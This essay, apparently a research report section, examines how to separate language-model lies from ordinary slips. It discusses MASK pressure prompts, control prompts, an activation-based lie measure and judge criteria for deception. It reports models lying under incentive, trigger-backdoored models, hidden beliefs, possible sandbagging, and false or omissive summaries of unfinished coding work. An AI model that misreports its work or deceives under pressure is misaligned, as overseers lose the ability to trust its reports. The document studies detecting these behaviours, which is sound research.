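Suppose a model has no tendency to lie and gives the right figure for the poverty rate nine times in ten, whatever the prompt. It has about a 73 per cent chance of getting all three neutral questions right, in which case the program would record that it holds a true belief. The model would then contradict that belief under the pressure prompt one time in ten, and the program would record each contradiction as a lie.

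Pressure prompts may also cause more slips than neutral questions do, because the model has to follow a scenario, keep to a role and write a document in which the fact is only one detail. The small models in Simhi's study slipped after much milder changes to the prompt.

How the researchers chose the prompts could add to the problem. They kept a prompt only if it drew a dishonest answer from a model. Scale Labs, whose parent company helped build MASK, says contributors wrote the prompts against particular models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A prompt that confused one of those models without making it lie could have passed this filter.

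Running each prompt ten times gives a rough idea of how common slips are. GPT-4o contradicted its beliefs on 44.5 per cent of examples in one run, and on 63.0 per cent in at least one of ten runs. If it lied every time on some examples and slipped at random, at a constant rate, on the rest, these figures would imply that it lied on about 42 per cent of examples and slipped about 4 per cent of the time on the others. Allowing for examples where it had no belief would raise the estimated slip rate but barely change the lie rate.

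That estimate assumes that lies recur on every run. A model that lies only occasionally would produce the same figures, so repetition cannot separate occasional lies from slips. Repetition also makes a score based on ten runs very sensitive to slips. A completely honest model with a slip rate of 8 per cent would contradict itself at least once in ten runs on 57 per cent of examples.

### A control prompt without the incentive

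A better remedy is to give the model a control prompt that is as long and complex as the pressure prompt but contains no reason to lie. If the pressure prompt is for a speech by an official who claims to have almost ended poverty, the control could be for a speech of the same length by an official presenting the year's statistics. The role, format and number of other facts should stay the same. Shi and colleagues list comparing conditions with different incentives as one of the main ways to look for deliberate deception.

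Suppose a model contradicts its belief in 30 per cent of statements under pressure and 8 per cent under the control. The simplest correction would subtract one from the other, giving 22 per cent. But some statements that the model lied about might have been wrong anyway, so a more careful calculation treats slips as affecting only the statements that were not lies:

contradictions under pressure = lies + (1 − lies) × slips

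0.30 = lies + (1 − lies) × 0.08

lies = (0.30 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.24

The estimated lie rate is about 24 per cent. The formula assumes that lies and slips are independent, meaning a model is just as likely to slip on the questions it lies about as on others. This assumption has only a moderate effect in this example. The lie rate would be 22 per cent if lies and slips never fell on the same questions, and 30 per cent if every slip fell on a question the model would have lied about anyway.

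A more serious problem would arise if the incentive made slips more likely, for instance because the pressure prompt mentions a false figure and the model copies it by accident. If the true slip rate under pressure were 15 per cent instead of 8, the lie rate would be only about 18 per cent. A good control should therefore mention the same figures. In the control, the official presenting the statistics could quote a rival's claim that poverty has almost vanished but have no reason to support it.

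The control also corrects for some of the judge's mistakes. If the judge misreads statements as contradictions equally often under both prompts, those mistakes are counted in the 8 per cent and the formula removes them.

For numerical facts, the direction of the error provides a second check. The official who claims to have ended poverty has a reason to understate the poverty rate but no reason to overstate it. Suppose 30 of 100 statements contradict the model's belief, with 4 giving a rate that is too high and 26 giving one that is too low. If slips are equally likely in either direction, about 4 of the low figures are probably slips too, which leaves about 22 lies.

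The best models now score so low that even rare slips can make up a large share of their supposed lies. Grok 4.6's total of 1.90 per cent includes both slips and lies, so if its slip rate were 1 per cent, its lie rate would be only about 0.9 per cent. A developer who compares the 1.90 per cent with Grok 4.5's 0.67 per cent cannot tell whether the newer model lies more or just slips more.

### A lying model and one trained only to be wrong

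Researchers have also looked for a difference between lies and mistakes in a model's internal activity. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained two copies of GPT-2 to give the same wrong answers to simple questions. The first gave them only when the prompt contained a trigger word, and otherwise answered correctly. The second learned only the wrong answers. Because the wrong answers were the same, Nyoma reasoned that a difference in activity when both models were wrong would come from the conflict between the first model's wrong answer and the correct one it had learned.

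The measure, called residual rank, describes how much of a model's activity lies outside its eight strongest patterns:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Here σ₁ is the strength of the strongest pattern, σ₂ that of the next strongest, and so on. Nyoma takes a high value as a sign of competing information. The study also tested ordinary chatbots with no special training, which lied because a role-playing prompt instructed them to. It compared these lies with wrong answers to questions the chatbots lacked the knowledge to answer.

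| Model | Honest answer | Wrong without lying | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.077 | 0.165 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.078 | 0.178 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.279 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.117 | 0.198 | 0.300 |

The lying GPT-2 models scored 2.1 to 2.3 times as high on the measure as those trained only to be wrong. In every pair of an honest answer and a lie from the same model, the measure identified the lie. On Phi-3-mini, every lie scored higher than every honest answer and every genuine mistake. The measure still detected lies when models were told to make them sound natural.

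The central comparison is flawed, however, because the trigger word makes the lying model's prompt longer, and residual rank rises with length. A text of eight tokens would score zero because it cannot have more than eight patterns, so a few extra tokens can matter a great deal in a short question. Nyoma checked for the effect of length in one Qwen model by padding its honest prompts, and the gap narrowed but remained on all 20 facts. But that check compared lies with honest answers, not with the answers of a model trained only to be wrong. Adding an equally long meaningless word to the second GPT-2 model's prompts would show whether length explains the difference between the two models.

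The second model may also have retained some of the facts. GPT-2 could have learned them in pretraining, and training on a few wrong answers would not necessarily erase them.

Nyoma acknowledges other limits. The largest model had 7 billion weights, and all the lies came from triggers, role-play or games in which the prompt called for deception. In the smallest Qwen model, genuine mistakes also raised the measure, so it partly reflected uncertainty. The study supports the idea that lies and mistakes can differ internally, but it does not yet provide a detector for lies a model tells without being prompted to.

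### Why labelled examples of deception are hard to obtain

Researchers need to test any lie detector on statements they already know to be lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not have enough of them. The paper is mainly about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

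A false statement can be a learned reflex rather than an attempt to change what the listener believes. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner will think. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only a response to the name. The same doubt applies to Nyoma's trigger word. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change what the listener seems to believe and see whether the model adapts its answers.

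A model may also say something false because it is playing a part, and Smith and colleagues criticise MASK on this point. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent who guards classified documents and has to answer the President's questions after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its reply like a scene from a thriller, with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, and assured the President that everything was secure. MASK's rules count this as a lie, although an actor who speaks false lines is not trying to deceive the audience.

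Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. The newer, larger models mostly rated them much less plausible than prompts from real developers, and Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The question itself may have influenced their answers, so the results do not show that the models noticed anything odd while responding to the original prompts. The results do make xAI's decision to exclude obvious role-play look reasonable, although a model could then keep a lie from being counted by adding a few stage directions.

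The prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually kept saying so even when they tried to get it to drop the role. They think Gemini may have believed the claim. If so, its statement "I am Qwen" was honest, even though it contradicted what Gemini says elsewhere. Evaluators can compare a statement with a belief measured in another conversation only if the belief stays the same, so Ren and colleagues left out prompts that offered new evidence.

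Training a model to lie does not ensure that its false statements are lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words without any belief about the sky's color.

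Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models that reveal a hidden belief in their thinking. One believes that its user is a woman. Asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine "contente". Asked directly whether the user is male or female, it says it has no information. The translation is strong evidence of the belief, because the model uses it in a task unrelated to the denial.

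Detectors that read internal activity or token probabilities typically scored 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie, where 0.5 is chance. On the 13 trained models, they scored only 0.50 to 0.65. A judge that read the models' thinking scored 0.82, but the researchers had chosen models whose thinking revealed the lie. They call this circular, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief already requires some way to detect the lie. These tests did not include Nyoma's measure, but they are a reason not to expect perfect results on instructed lies to carry over to other kinds.

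### Ruling out ordinary errors

Some researchers now require positive evidence of deception. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge reads the question, the model's thinking and its answer. To call the answer deceptive, the judge must identify who would be misled, what they would wrongly believe, and what shows that this was deliberate. Neither a false statement nor a contradiction between the thinking and the answer is enough.

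The judge's criteria require it to consider innocent explanations first, including miscalculations, misread options, typing errors, formatting errors and mix-ups between option labels. If a model works out that the answer is Canberra, which is option B, and then writes "C", the judge should not flag it unless something else suggests an intention to mislead. MASK could count the same answer as a lie. The judge agreed well with human annotators, scoring 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed lies and false alarms.

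These strict criteria can miss lies because a model can deceive without writing down a plan. Smith and colleagues warn that labels based on a model's thinking class all such deception as harmless. The strict criteria probably undercount lies and MASK's comparison probably overcounts them, so using both on the same answers would give a useful range.

Asad and colleagues also asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct and, separately, how firmly it could defend that answer. When an answer was deceptive, models often rated their ability to defend it higher than its likelihood of being correct. On two tests that did not ask models to say anything false, low likelihood ratings distinguished deceptive answers from others with scores of 0.72 to 0.88 for two models, where 0.5 is chance.

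The method failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer wrongly whenever an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name, appeared. On average, two of these models rated their false answers about 85 per cent likely to be correct, much as they rated their true ones. If those ratings are sincere, the training changed what the models believe when the trigger is present, so their answers are wrong but not lies.

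### Overconfidence, abstention and unfinished work

Why an answer is wrong also affects how to judge behaviour that MASK does not test. A model that confidently states a falsehood is being honest about its belief if it would repeat that falsehood in any neutral conversation. If its answers in neutral conversations vary, it has no settled belief, and a confident statement overstates how much it knows.

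Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, measured this with 3,000 questions that models should not be able to answer reliably, such as those about events after their training or invented people. They scored how often a model declined or hedged, how often it avoided a flat false statement, and how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy. Combined scores for 14 models ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. Almost all the models did very well when a document contained the answer, so poor reading does not explain the range.

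A low score on this test does not prove dishonesty. The model may be bad at judging what it knows, which is a skill gap, or it may guess because earlier tests rewarded guessing. Asking it separately for the probability that its answer is right can help distinguish these causes. A model that gives 20 per cent to an answer it has just stated as fact could have warned the user. A model that gives 95 per cent and is usually wrong needs to get better at judging what it knows before it can give such a warning.

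"I don't know" can be misleading too. A model that gives the correct poverty rate in every neutral conversation, but says it does not know when the figure would embarrass someone, has misreported its own knowledge. MASK treats this as evasion, not a lie. If the model recalls the figure only occasionally, the same reply may be accurate. The reply may also be a habit learned from training that discourages guessing. More generally, a test score below a model's ability does not by itself show whether the model held back deliberately.

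False reports of finished work, like those Greenblatt described, are harder to judge because the researcher has to establish what the model believed about work it had just done. The researcher can show the model the record of that work in a new conversation and ask neutrally whether each step succeeded. If the model misreads the error messages there too, its false report was probably a competence failure. If it reads them correctly, it was able to report the failure, and the researcher still has to find out why it didn't.

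The control for MASK would also work here. The model could write one summary for a grader who rewards finished jobs, and another of equal length for an engineer who will continue the work and needs to know what is missing. If it leaves out failures equally often in both, it is probably losing track of them, but if it leaves out more for the grader, the incentive is the likelier cause.

Without such a comparison, even a large improvement is ambiguous. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for dishonest summaries of coding work, which were 65.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6 per cent for Fable 5. Fable 5 may be more willing to report its failures, or better at noticing them.

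Many false reports also mislead by omission, as when a summary lists the tests that passed and leaves out the one that failed. Shi and colleagues found that all 50 of the deception tests they surveyed cover invented claims, but only 18 per cent cover omissions. Researchers testing for omissions have to decide beforehand what a complete report would contain, then check separately that the model knew each item it left out.
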